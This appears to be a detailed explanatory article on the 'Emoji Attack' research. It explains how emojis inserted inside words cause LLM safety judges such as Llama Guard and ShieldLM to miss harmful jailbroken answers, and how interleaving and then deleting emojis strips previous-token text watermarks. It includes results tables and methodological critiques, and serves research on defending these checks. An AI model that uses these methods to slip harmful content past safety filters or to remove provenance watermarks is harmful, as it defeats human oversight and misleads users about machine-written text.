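# The Emoji Attack on AI safety judges

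## What the Emoji Attack is, and the older watermark attack with the same name

The Emoji Attack gets harmful text past an AI safety filter by putting emojis inside the words. The filter is itself a language model that reads what another model has written and labels it safe or unsafe. Zhipeng Wei, Yuqi Liu and N. Benjamin Erichson reported the weakness in November 2024. People were already using the name for a different trick, from December 2022, that removes the hidden statistical mark some developers put into AI-written text. Both tricks can start with a chatbot that writes emojis on request, and papers on either subject tend to call it just "the emoji attack".

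The filter is a judge model that checks the answers of a target model, the language model that responds to the user's prompt. The judge reads each answer before the user sees it and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". The system shows the user answers labeled "safe" and replaces those labeled "unsafe" with a refusal. Developers add this check because, although they train target models to refuse harmful requests, people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its training should have ruled out. With a judge in place, harmful text reaches the user only if the target model writes it and the judge misses it.

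Some developers train a judge specially for this job and run it as a filter, called a guard model. Others ask a general-purpose model for a verdict. Developers also use judges outside chat. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, lists evaluation, reinforcement learning with AI feedback, search ranking and agents' choice of tools among their uses. A blind spot in a judge can therefore distort a safety measurement as well as let a bad answer through.

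### What a judge reads

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary that typically has 50,000 entries or more. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. As a result, common words become single tokens while rare words stay in several pieces.

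The word "airport", for example, is common enough to be a single token in a typical vocabulary. If a symbol comes after the third letter, the tokenizer can no longer merge the letters on either side of it, so the model receives "air", then one or more tokens for the symbol, then "port". If the symbol comes one letter later, the pieces may be "air", "p", the symbol and "ort", which means little by itself. The exact splits vary by tokenizer.

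For each token, the model then looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training that represents the token in all later computation. The embedding of "airport" reflects the sentences in which the word occurred, about flights and terminals. Those of "air" and "port" reflect sentences about breathing, weather, ships and wine. A person can read "air", a smiley and "port" as "airport" with little delay. A model may also do so, because later layers of the network mix information between neighbouring tokens, but this is not guaranteed.

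### The claim, and the judges behind it

In *Emoji Attack*, Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) claim that judge models change their verdicts when a separator splits words into unusual tokens, a weakness they name token segmentation bias. They argue that emojis exploit this bias better than plain separators, and that a jailbroken target model will insert the emojis itself. With emojis inserted this way, the share of harmful responses that ten judges labelled unsafe fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

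*Emoji Attack* argues for using emojis rather than, say, spaces because an emoji has a meaning of its own. Its lay summary notes that a flame can mean that something is exciting or that it is on fire, and suggests that a smiling face may soften the tone of a toxic message. The paper therefore proposes that emojis both break up tokens and mislead the judge about a message's tone, and these two mechanisms need separate evidence.

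The three researchers first posted the work under the title *Emoji Attack: A Method for Misleading Judge LLMs in Safety Risk Detection*. They presented it in July 2025 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, with a new subtitle that puts jailbreaks first. They last revised it in August 2025.

Four of their ten judges are guard models. Meta built Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 on its Llama models. ShieldLM is a version of the 7-billion-parameter model InternLM2 trained further to spot safety risks, and WildGuard is a similar moderation model. The other six are general models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek. All ten date from early 2025 or before and are well behind the models of late 2026.

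The general models are not built to label responses safe or unsafe, so the researchers prompted them to score how harmful a response was and set a threshold for unsafe. GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as unsafe. The other five scored from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as unsafe. Whether a general model "misses" a harmful response therefore depends partly on the threshold, and a drop from 5 to 4 on the 10-point scale counts the same as a drop from 10 to 1.

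### The attack on watermarks

The older attack concerns a detector of a much simpler kind. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that a program can later recognise the text as machine-written. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the design that most later work starts from. It acts each time the model is about to choose a token:

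1. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, takes the token just before.
2. That number seeds a random split of the whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The model adds a small bonus to the score of every green token and then picks as usual.

The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green word when many words would fit, but it changes almost nothing when only one would, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This protects the quality of the text but leaves no watermark at that point.

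The detector does not need the model. It needs the tokenizer and the hash function, with which it rebuilds the green list at every position and counts how many tokens are green. A person who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about as often as chance dictates. The test statistic measures the excess:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and g is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The value z is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked when z is above 4, which gives about three false alarms in 100,000. With 200 tokens and a green share of one half, the count expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 150 green tokens has a z of about 7.1, well above the threshold.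 In the paper's trial with these settings, the texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of them.

The watermark holds up well under ordinary editing. Changing one token can turn at most two tokens from green to red, the changed token and the next one, whose green list depends on it. For a strict version of the scheme, in which the model never picks red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a 1,000-token text still has a z-score of about 6.3 after an editor changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible.

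The emoji trick gets round this without changing any words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues credit it to Riley Goodside, who showed it on ChatGPT on 15 December 2022. The user asks the model to write an emoji after every word or token and then deletes the emojis. Suppose the model writes "The 🙂 plane 🙂 left 🙂 late". The token before "plane" was an emoji, so the emoji determined the green list, and the model was more likely to choose a word on that list. Once the user has deleted the emojis, "plane" follows "The", so the detector uses the green list for "The" instead. The two lists are unrelated, so "plane" is now green only by chance, as is every other word. Of the 200 tokens in the example above, about 100 will be green instead of 150, and z falls to near 0.

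The expected green count is slightly higher when the emojis stand between words instead of between tokens. A long word that takes up three tokens has no emoji inside it, so its second and third tokens keep their original predecessors and therefore their original lists. If 40 of the 200 tokens kept their lists and three quarters of those were green, the expected count would be 110 and z about 1.4, which is still too low for the detector to flag the text.

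Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered such prompts the strongest attacks on watermarks that they knew of, but they measured a different attack, in which a second model rewrites parts of the text. They also listed drawbacks of the prompts: the model has to follow an odd rule for pages without writing worse, the user pays for all the extra tokens, and the emojis use up room in the model's context. They proposed training models to reject these requests. In *MarkMyWords*, a benchmark for watermarks, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) state that the trick defeats every scheme that draws its randomness from the preceding text. They didn't test it because it modifies the prompt, and suggested that advanced prompt filtering might catch it. The drawbacks and the need for a capable model mattered more in 2023 than they do now.

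### Watermarks that survive it

The obvious fix for this weakness is to stop tying the green list to the previous token. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) uses one green list for the whole text. "Plane" is then green or red regardless of the word before it, so deleting the emojis doesn't change the green count among the remaining words. The watermark also survives ordinary edits better, because altering one token now affects the green or red status of one token instead of two. Zhao and colleagues describe their scheme as twice as robust as the original, though their own bounds give a factor of 1.8 when the green list holds half the vocabulary.

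They also consider the case in which the emojis stay in the text. Suppose a text has 200 words and 200 copies of one emoji, for a total of 400 tokens. If the emoji is red, a watermarked text with 150 green words has fewer green tokens than the expected 200, so its z is −5 and the watermark goes undetected. If the emoji is green, a human-written text would reach a z of about 10 and be wrongly flagged as watermarked. To avoid these errors, they count each distinct token once, so the 200 emojis count as one.

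Someone who collects enough of the model's output can begin to guess which words are on a fixed list, and could then avoid them or use them to make a human text look machine-written. Zhao and colleagues accept this risk for the sake of robustness and propose replacing the list from time to time. They also concede that no watermark of this family, including theirs, would survive if a model wrote its whole answer in a code that the user could reverse. They dismissed that danger because the effort would ruin the model's prose, but this reasoning was based on the models of 2023 and may not apply to later ones.

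Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the attack in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, using asterisks instead of emojis. They had the chat version of LLaMA-7B write an asterisk after each word, deleted the asterisks and ran three detectors on the remaining text. The fixed-list detector still caught 88.8% of the texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their own method, a neural detector trained on text with noise added to both word content and word order, caught 87.0% at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The third, SIR, which ties its lists to the meaning of the preceding text, caught 75.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

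This is decent but incomplete evidence that a fixed list withstands the attack. Without any attack, all three methods caught over 99% of texts from the plain LLaMA-7B. Feng and colleagues give no baseline for the chat version, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the asterisks caused. They also didn't test the original scheme with its previous-token hash. The only basis for saying it would fail is the arithmetic above, though that is hard to dispute.

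Watermark designers still seed on earlier text. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a hash of the preceding text as the standard first step, and its experiments seed every scheme on the four previous tokens. According to *Watermarking* (2026), Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also generally uses a four-token window, and its evaluation covered about 20 million live Gemini responses. A wider window makes the lists harder to learn but also more fragile, because with a four-token window, one changed token changes the lists for the next four.

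Watermarks of this family are now reaching ordinary users. Bergmann (2026) reports in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models will write watermarked text. Simons (2026) adds in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that the system builds on SynthID-Text. If Anthropic also kept SynthID-Text's seeding, the emoji trick should in principle work on Claude's watermark, provided that Claude writes the emojis when asked. Changing words is a simpler kind of tampering that can also greatly reduce detection. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's text watermark is detected in about 80% of 200-token passages, but in 17% once a quarter of the words are changed.

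One repair that looks promising, though limited, is to clean the text before hashing it. In an example from *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), an attacker swapped 81 letters for look-alike characters. A watermark seeded on cleaned-up text kept its score of 11.29, while one seeded on raw tokens fell to 1.81. Similarly, a generator could skip emojis when it computes seeds, so that deleting them later would not damage the watermark. But any agreed word can replace the emoji, which is why the attack is also called the "Pineapple attack", and no clean-up rule can skip every word.

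The other line uses error-correcting codes, which can recover a signal after part of it is lost. According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), these schemes can easily be made to withstand the classic attack, which puts one emoji after each token. Emojis at random places, or emojis that far outnumber the words, remain a problem. A regular pattern also helps the defender in the original scheme. If the same emoji follows every token, the model chose all its words under the one list set by that emoji, so a detector that guessed the emoji could rebuild the list.

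### One name, different attacks

The watermark attack defeats a counting test. The text may be a harmless essay, and the emojis are removed before the detector sees it. The count fails because the detector can no longer tell which list the model was using. The attack on judges instead interferes with a neural network's reading of harmful content. The emojis sit inside the words and are still there when the judge reads them. As far as anyone can tell, they work by changing the tokens and the mood of the passage. Deleting the emojis would put these words back together, whereas the watermark attack depends on deleting them.

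The watermark attack's effect is also easier to predict, because anyone with the formula can work out what interleaved emojis do to a previous-token watermark. No formula predicts how "air🙂port" will affect a judge's output, so the size of that effect has to be measured by experiment for each judge.

*RMCW* (2026), a new watermark design, tests an "Emoji Attack" in which someone adds an emoji after every word of a finished text and leaves it there. This differs from both of the original attacks with that name. In a separate line of work, researchers write the prompt itself partly in emojis to get past the target model's refusals, with no judge or watermark involved. In *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Gopinadh and Hussain (2026) tried 50 such prompts on four small open models in January 2026. They succeeded with five each on Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B (10%), three on Llama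 3 8B (6%) and none on Qwen 2 7B.

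## What happens when words in a harmful text are split

Wei, Liu and Erichson first tested, without a target model, whether split words mislead a judge. They inserted separators inside the words of existing harmful texts and compared each judge's labels before and after. The wording stays the same, so a clear change in the labels must come from the inserted characters. An ordinary user couldn't do this to a chatbot, because the judge reads the target model's answer before the user can edit it. The test therefore measures how sensitive a judge is to the separators, and gives little evidence of how often a real attack would succeed. They call this setting "white-box", which usually means that the attacker can look inside the model, but they didn't need to look inside the judges.

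Wei and colleagues split each word in 402 short offensive phrases with a space in the middle, then gave both the original and split versions to the four guard models. Unsafe labels fell by 12% on average. Short phrases are hard to judge because they offer little context for recovering a broken word. Some may also have been doubtful cases before they were split. The paper's chart of unsafe labels only goes up to 300, which suggests that the judges labeled roughly a quarter or more of the intact phrases safe.

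### The same responses in four versions

The larger test used 1,432 harmful responses, from 2 to 836 words long. Some came from AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Others were outputs of GPT and Llama 2 that Helbling and colleagues published in 2023. The rest came from Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 collection of red-teaming attempts, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

The judges classified each harmful response in four versions: unchanged, with words split by spaces, with emojis at random positions inside the words, and with emojis at chosen positions. The judges were the four guard models, which anyone can download, and four commercial models. The unsafe prediction ratio is the share of these responses that a judge labels unsafe, so a lower ratio means the judge missed more harmful responses.

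| Judge | Unchanged | Split by spaces | Emojis, random positions | Emojis, chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 51.3% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 56.4% |
| **Average, open judges** | 83.0% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 87.7% |
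| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| **Average, commercial judges** | 85.7% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| **Average, all eight** | 84.4% | 75.5% | 67.2% | 65.2% |

ShieldLM did worst, flagging about 1,120 of the 1,432 responses when they were intact and about 43 when they had emojis at chosen positions. For three of the four open judges, emojis did far more damage than spaces. Randomly placed emojis lowered Llama Guard's ratio by 25.6 points more than spaces did, Llama Guard 2's by 16.5 more and ShieldLM's by 30.8 more. WildGuard's ratio fell by almost the same amount with either, 32 points with spaces and 32.3 with randomly placed emojis.

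The average over all eight judges fell from 84.4% to 65.2%. The open judges' average fell by about 47 points, while the commercial judges' average rose by about 8, and no commercial judge got worse in this test. The combined average therefore understates the drop for the open judges and could lead a reader to think the commercial judges were moderately vulnerable.

Most of the rise among commercial judges comes from GPT-3.5, which went from 58.3% to 87.7%. The other three started above 90% and moved by two points or less, which is too little to draw much of a conclusion from. GPT-3.5's starting figure is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues gave its ratio on 1,432 responses as 48.5%, and left GPT-3.5 out of the comparison because the other judges did better. The 10-point difference between versions is large, but it doesn't account for the 29-point rise.

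Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have been trained on similar datasets. This is plausible, since the responses came from published collections, and the commercial judges missed more when the responses were newly generated. Familiarity with the data can explain why GPT-4, Gemini and Claude held steady, but not why GPT-3.5 flagged so few of the intact responses or why splitting the words made it flag more. In the July 2025 slides *Improving Safety and Security of Neural Networks* (Erichson, 2025), the team says it would like to better understand the differences between models, and notes that it has no access to the commercial models' weights.

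GPT-3.5 may have treated split words as a warning sign. The test can't rule this out, because all 1,432 responses count as harmful, and a judge that flagged anything odd-looking would score 100%. Running harmless texts through the same four versions would show whether GPT-3.5 had become better at spotting harm or just more likely to flag text with emojis.

### Do shifted embeddings explain the misses?

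Wei and colleagues explain the open judges' misses by a shift in embeddings. If the embeddings of the pieces are far from that of the whole word, the judge may no longer connect the pieces with anything harmful. The paper's formal definition of token segmentation bias already includes this shift, so using the term assumes that explanation, although the ratios in the table show only that the verdicts changed.

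To measure the shift, they use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A low similarity between a word and its split version means a large shift.

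Wei and colleagues calculated the similarities with gtr-t5-xl, a semantic search model that turns text into 768 numbers. They then sorted phrases into four bands by the probability of "unsafe" that Llama Guard gave them. Phrases in the lower bands tended to have lower similarities, which means larger shifts.

This is only a correlation. The embeddings come from gtr-t5-xl, which has its own tokenizer and learned weights, so they don't show what happened inside Llama Guard. The comparison also covers no other judge. Finally, it relates the shift to the level of the unsafe probability, but the explanation is about how much the split changed that probability. A phrase that had a low unsafe probability before the split would be in the lowest band whatever effect the split had.

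The test with chosen positions is better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the size of the shift. They placed emojis to enlarge the shift measured by gtr-t5-xl, which lowered the open judges' average ratio about 5 points further than random placement did. The extra drop was between 3.9 and 6.2 points for each of the four judges, so the shift in one model does help to predict the misses of others. This drop is small next to the 42-point drop from random placement. Embeddings could still matter more than this suggests, since a random cut may already produce most of the possible shift. But moving the cut also changes the pieces of the word, and the test can't separate the effect of the shift from, say, the effect of how easy those pieces are to recognise.

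The paper also plots attention values inside Llama Guard, though only for one short phrase containing the word "airport". These values indicate how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. Llama Guard's tokenizer cuts "airport" into "air" and "port". After further splitting, the fragments "ir" and "p" had a stronger link than "air" and "port" had before. Splitting therefore changed how the model processed the phrase, but one example can't establish that this change is what turns an "unsafe" verdict into a "safe" one.

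If the explanation is right, adding more emojis to a response should also move its embedding further and make a judge less likely to flag it. In the appendix, Wei and colleagues instead describe a "gradual increase" in the unsafe ratio as the number of emojis grows, which would count against the explanation. The chart beside this text indicates that "increase" is a slip for "decrease". It plots Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 for 0 to 100 emojis, on a scale from 45% to 80%. Without emojis, the two judges flag 81.3% and 79.1% of the responses, so their curves start at the top of the scale and can only go down. The same slip appears in the paper's first version.

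The fall also seems to be gradual. Llama Guard's ratio with emojis throughout the text was 39.0% or lower, which is below the chart's scale. So 100 emojis probably don't produce the full effect, which is unsurprising because the longest responses have more than 800 words. According to the appendix, even a small number of emojis can get a response past the judge. That may be true of responses near the borderline, but if the fall is gradual, a few emojis change few verdicts.

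### What the emoji itself adds

Splitting words can mislead a judge even without an emoji, as the results with spaces show. Wei and colleagues also tried eight ordinary punctuation marks on Llama Guard, including the comma and the percent sign, and these lowered its unsafe ratio too.

An emoji's meaning can also affect the judge without splitting any words. In another appendix, Wei and colleagues added an emoji to the end of each of about 400 offensive phrases and recorded the probability Llama Guard assigned to "unsafe". A smiley tended to lower that probability, and a middle-finger emoji tended to raise it. If emojis worked only by breaking up tokens, neither should have had much effect there, and the two certainly shouldn't have had opposite effects.

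Later notes from the same team support this. Erichson concludes that the attack depends on "the specific meaning or representation" of the emoji as well as on the split. That wording covers both what an emoji means and how a tokenizer encodes it. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report on the project from the website of a US security research community, adds that Llama Guard and ChatGPT-3.5 classify some emojis differently. It also notes that emojis are hard to sort into positive and negative because age groups can read the same one differently. In preliminary tests with a Chinese-language version of Llama 3.1, splits also misled the model, and emojis lowered its unsafe rate.

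None of this shows how much of the drop on the 1,432 responses came from meaning and how much from splitting. It would help to test the same responses with the same number of the same emojis placed between whole words. If the ratio barely changed, splitting would account for most of the drop. If it fell nearly as far as before, the judges would mainly be reacting to the smileys or to the clutter.

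Emojis in prompts may also change how a model represents harmful meaning. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) compared harmful requests written partly in emojis with plain versions of the same requests. It found a gap between models' internal representations of the two, which it attributes to tokenization and which seems to make models less sensitive to the harm. This fits the embedding explanation only loosely, because the emojis carry part of the request and the model is answering the request rather than acting as a judge.

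### Reading a split word and judging it

There is good evidence that language models can read words in unfamiliar pieces. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only how text was divided into tokens, so that a model might receive "air" and "port" where it would normally receive "airport". They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. With random divisions, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. Even with the text split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

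Llama-3.1 correctly repeated oddly split words 92% of the time. But when Zheng and colleagues asked it to distinguish misspelled words from correctly spelled words that had been oddly split, it was right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could recover the word, but it seems to have treated the odd split as a typo.

These results refute the simplest embedding explanation, that a split word becomes meaningless to the model, but not the measured drop in the judges' ratios. Zheng and colleagues inserted nothing into the text, whereas the emoji test put a foreign symbol inside many words. They also tested chat models on general tasks, and a model can understand a text well enough to answer questions about it and still change its safety verdict.

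Some of Zheng and colleagues' findings suggest that judges could be more vulnerable than chat models. All three models coped better with split words when they could write a free answer than when they had to answer a multiple-choice question. Llama-3.1 kept 90.3% of its normal performance with free answers and 85.6% with multiple choice. The researchers suspect that a free answer helps because the model can then build on its own words, which are divided normally. A guard model that outputs a single label would get little of that help.

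They also found that stronger models generally lost less, which may be another reason the commercial judges held steady. Among the four open judges, though, doing well at the ordinary task gave no protection. WildGuard flagged the most intact responses, but adding spaces alone still lowered its detection rate by 32 points.

The closest evidence on judges comes from *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025). Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma missed more harmful requests when the same text was divided into different tokens, even though language models still understood text divided this way. The paper suggests that models learn to read from an enormous amount of text, enough to understand unusual divisions, but learn about safety from far less. If so, a judge could recognise a harmful word in pieces and still not react to it as it would to the whole word.

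## What happens when a jailbroken model is asked to write with emojis

A user who can't edit what the judge reads can still get the chatbot to write with emojis. In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues therefore changed the prompt instead of the response. They took prompts that already jailbroke the target model and added a harmless example of the emoji style for it to imitate. The target model answered in that style, and the judge read the result. The researchers call this setting "black-box" because the attacker needs no access to the judge.

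Asking a jailbroken model to write with emojis is much closer to real use than putting emojis into fixed texts, but the results are harder to interpret because the request can change what the model writes as well as how its words are split.

### The test on ten judges

The target model was gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. A prompt counted as successful if the model's answer contained no phrases from a list of refusals. Wei and colleagues started with seven published jailbreak methods and dropped three that had fewer than five successful prompts. The other four supplied 552 successful prompts: 57 from DeepInception, 93 from ReNeLLM, 197 from Jailbroken and 205 from CodeChameleon. Broadly, DeepInception and ReNeLLM place a request inside an invented scene, CodeChameleon presents it as a coding task, and Jailbroken disguises it in other formats.

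The ten judges then labelled the answers written with and without emojis. For the general models, the label again depended on a score threshold. The table shows the unsafe prediction ratio over all 552 prompts.

| Judge | Without emojis | With emojis | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.9% | 31.0% | −13.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 56.7% | 45.7% | −11.0 |
| ShieldLM | 58.3% | 25.0% | −33.3 |
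| WildGuard | 69.2% | 46.9% | −22.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.3% | 46.7% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 77.5% | −6.6 |
| Gemini | 62.7% | 56.7% | −6.0 |
| Claude | 59.2% | 47.3% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek | 69.4% | 70.7% | +1.3 |
| o3-mini | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.5 |
| **Average** | 62.4% | 50.4% | −12.0 |

The average judge flagged about 344 of the 552 answers without emojis and about 278 with them, a fall of 12 percentage points, or about 19% of the starting value. Wei and colleagues call this a "12% reduction", which is easy to misread as a relative figure. The 12% drop they found when they split short phrases with spaces is a separate result.

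ShieldLM lost more than half of its detections, WildGuard about a third, and GPT-4 about 8%. DeepSeek flagged slightly more answers than before. Wei and colleagues write that they can't tell why o3-mini lost detections and DeepSeek didn't, since both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

### Why the headline figure kept shrinking

In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, the average drop was 15.8% across six judges. Wei and colleagues added Gemini and Claude in the second version, from February 2025, and the average drop across the eight judges was 14.1%. It was 12% after they added DeepSeek and o3-mini.

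The average drop shrank between versions because four judges were added, not because the attack got weaker. In the table above, the six original judges still have an average drop of 15.8 points, while the four additions all fell by less than that or rose. A different choice of judges would change the average again, since the four guard models fell by 20.1 points on average and the six general models by 6.6. The most similar judge in the table is therefore a better guide to how exposed a particular filter is than the average.

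The results also depend on the jailbreak. Asking for emojis lowered the share of answers flagged in 31 of the 40 pairings of ten judges with four jailbreak methods, left it unchanged in one and raised it in eight. The share fell for all ten judges with ReNeLLM, by 22.7 percentage points on average, but rose for five with DeepInception.

DeepInception also produced the largest drop among the 40 pairs. ShieldLM's ratio fell from 71.9% to 3.5%, or from 41 flagged answers to 2, out of 57. This was about twice ShieldLM's drop over all 552 prompts. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* lists this result and the 12% as the paper's main findings, without giving the sample size or naming the jailbreak.

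Wei and colleagues suggest that the eight rises happened because the model put too few emojis in its answers. That could explain why a ratio didn't fall, but it should then have stayed about the same. Gemini flagged 37 DeepInception answers, up from 22. Emojis had moved its ratio by only about one point in the fixed texts, so the increase probably came from differences in content between the new answers and the old ones.

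### Other emojis, and an optimised suffix

Wei and colleagues repeated the CodeChameleon part of the test with several other emojis and with a mixture. All four guard models flagged fewer answers no matter which emoji the target model used. Mixing emojis gave no further advantage.

The general models were much less consistent. GPT-4 flagged 73.7% of the CodeChameleon answers without emojis and 58.0% with the emoji from the main test, but between 83.0% and 92.7% with the alternatives. GPT-4's overall ratio in the main test would have gone up instead of down if the CodeChameleon prompts had used any of those alternatives. DeepSeek flagged 51.2% of the answers without emojis and between 47.3% and 82.8% with them, depending on the emoji.

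Wei and colleagues conclude that the general models take an emoji's meaning into account and can be fooled by it. SoS-VO likewise reports that negative emojis go with more "unsafe" labels. GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern well, since its highest ratio came with an innocent-looking emoji. The target model also had to write a new batch of answers for each emoji, so the differences between emojis may partly come from differences in the answers.

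The researchers also compared emojis with an optimised suffix, an established kind of attack. A search program called GCG uses a model's internal workings to build a string of odd tokens that pushes the model towards a chosen output. The researchers built one such string against Llama Guard, using 30 harmful responses, and had the target model include it in its CodeChameleon answers.

| Judge | CodeChameleon alone | With emojis | With the suffix |
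|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 23.4% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.5% | 31.2% | 48.0% |
| ShieldLM | 38.5% | 18.5% | 90.7% |
| WildGuard | 47.8% | 32.2% | 61.8% |

The suffix worked better than the emojis on Llama Guard, the judge it was tuned on. The other three judges flagged more answers with the suffix than with nothing added. Erichson presents this as evidence that emojis generalise across models and optimised strings do not. The result points that way, but one string tuned on one judge is a weak comparison, and a string tuned on several judges at once might have done better. Unlike the suffix, emojis require no search and no access to any judge.

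### Were the new answers as harmful as the old ones?

In the fixed-text test, the harmful content stayed the same, so any label that changed to "safe" was a mistake. In this test, the target model wrote a new answer each time. A 2023 model that has to break up its own text with emojis throughout may leave out a step, drift off topic or stop making sense. If the answer is no longer harmful, "safe" is the correct label.

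This objection is an inference from the design, and nobody has shown how many answers it applies to. But Wei and colleagues report no human labels for either set of answers, so their results can't rule it out. Even if the emojis had no effect on the judges, the 12-point drop would still appear if only 66 of the 344 answers that the average judge flagged had become harmless.

The check for refusal phrases offers little protection, because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword check with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers, and the two agreed on 62. The keyword check counted as successes 53.2% of the answers that the experts considered failed jailbreaks.

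A second set of human labels covers two of the same jailbreak methods. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 answers that GPT-4o mini had given to eight kinds of jailbreak, including CodeChameleon and DeepInception. None was an explicit refusal, yet human labelers judged only 73 (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. The rest weren't necessarily harmless, because an answer can contain harmful text even when the jailbreak fails. Still, the low success rate makes it likely that some of the 552 answers were harmless even before emojis were involved.

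For CodeChameleon, the ten judges flagged an average of only 46.2% of the answers when these contained no emojis. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the code format misleads judges, but it's equally possible that many of the answers weren't harmful. With emojis inside its words, a refusal might also not match any phrase on the list used to detect refusals.

There is better evidence that jailbreaks can damage the quality of an answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the results. They define the tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

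tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

A model that normally answers 90% of questions correctly but only 45% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 0.5. The 45% excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the loss of accuracy when the model answers. Across eight jailbreaks, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and methods that heavily rewrote the request tended to reduce accuracy the most.

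Nikolić and colleagues did not test emojis or any of the four methods in the emoji test, and a wrong answer to a dangerous question can still deserve an "unsafe" label. Their results are still relevant because they show that a model can stop refusing but write much worse than usual. A check for refusal phrases can't detect this drop in quality.

### The commercial judges

The objection would explain why GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude all flagged fewer answers when the target model wrote the emojis, even though they did not miss more harmful content when the researchers inserted emojis into fixed texts. If the emojis themselves don't mislead these judges, an obvious possible cause is that the answers contained less harmful content.

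Wei and colleagues instead suggest that familiarity with the fixed texts hid a weakness that appeared only with new answers.

Both explanations fit the averages, but the results for individual jailbreaks help a little in distinguishing them. With ReNeLLM, even DeepSeek's ratio fell by 16 points, though it rose or barely moved with the other three methods. Less harmful answers would produce this kind of shared drop. But with DeepInception, ShieldLM flagged only 2 of the 57 emoji answers, while GPT-4 flagged 49 and DeepSeek 47. Harmless answers can explain ShieldLM's drop only if GPT-4 and DeepSeek were both wrong about almost all the answers they flagged.

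The objection therefore undermines the results for general models much more than those for guard models. The fixed-text test had already shown that emojis alone make guard models miss harmful content. For general models, the test with newly written answers is the only evidence of a weakness, and most of their drops are small.

One simple way to separate the two explanations would be to delete the emojis from the answers and run the judges again. If a judge now flagged an answer it had passed, the emojis had caused the judge to miss the harm. If most of the "safe" labels stayed, the answers themselves had probably changed. The researchers could also insert emojis by hand into the jailbroken answers written without them, which were just as new to the judges.

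### How far a judge can stand in for a person

A strong judge such as GPT-4 may work quite well in ordinary conditions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, a GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts on 92 of the 100 answers. Mu compared six evaluation methods, and the best one, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, matched human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on another.

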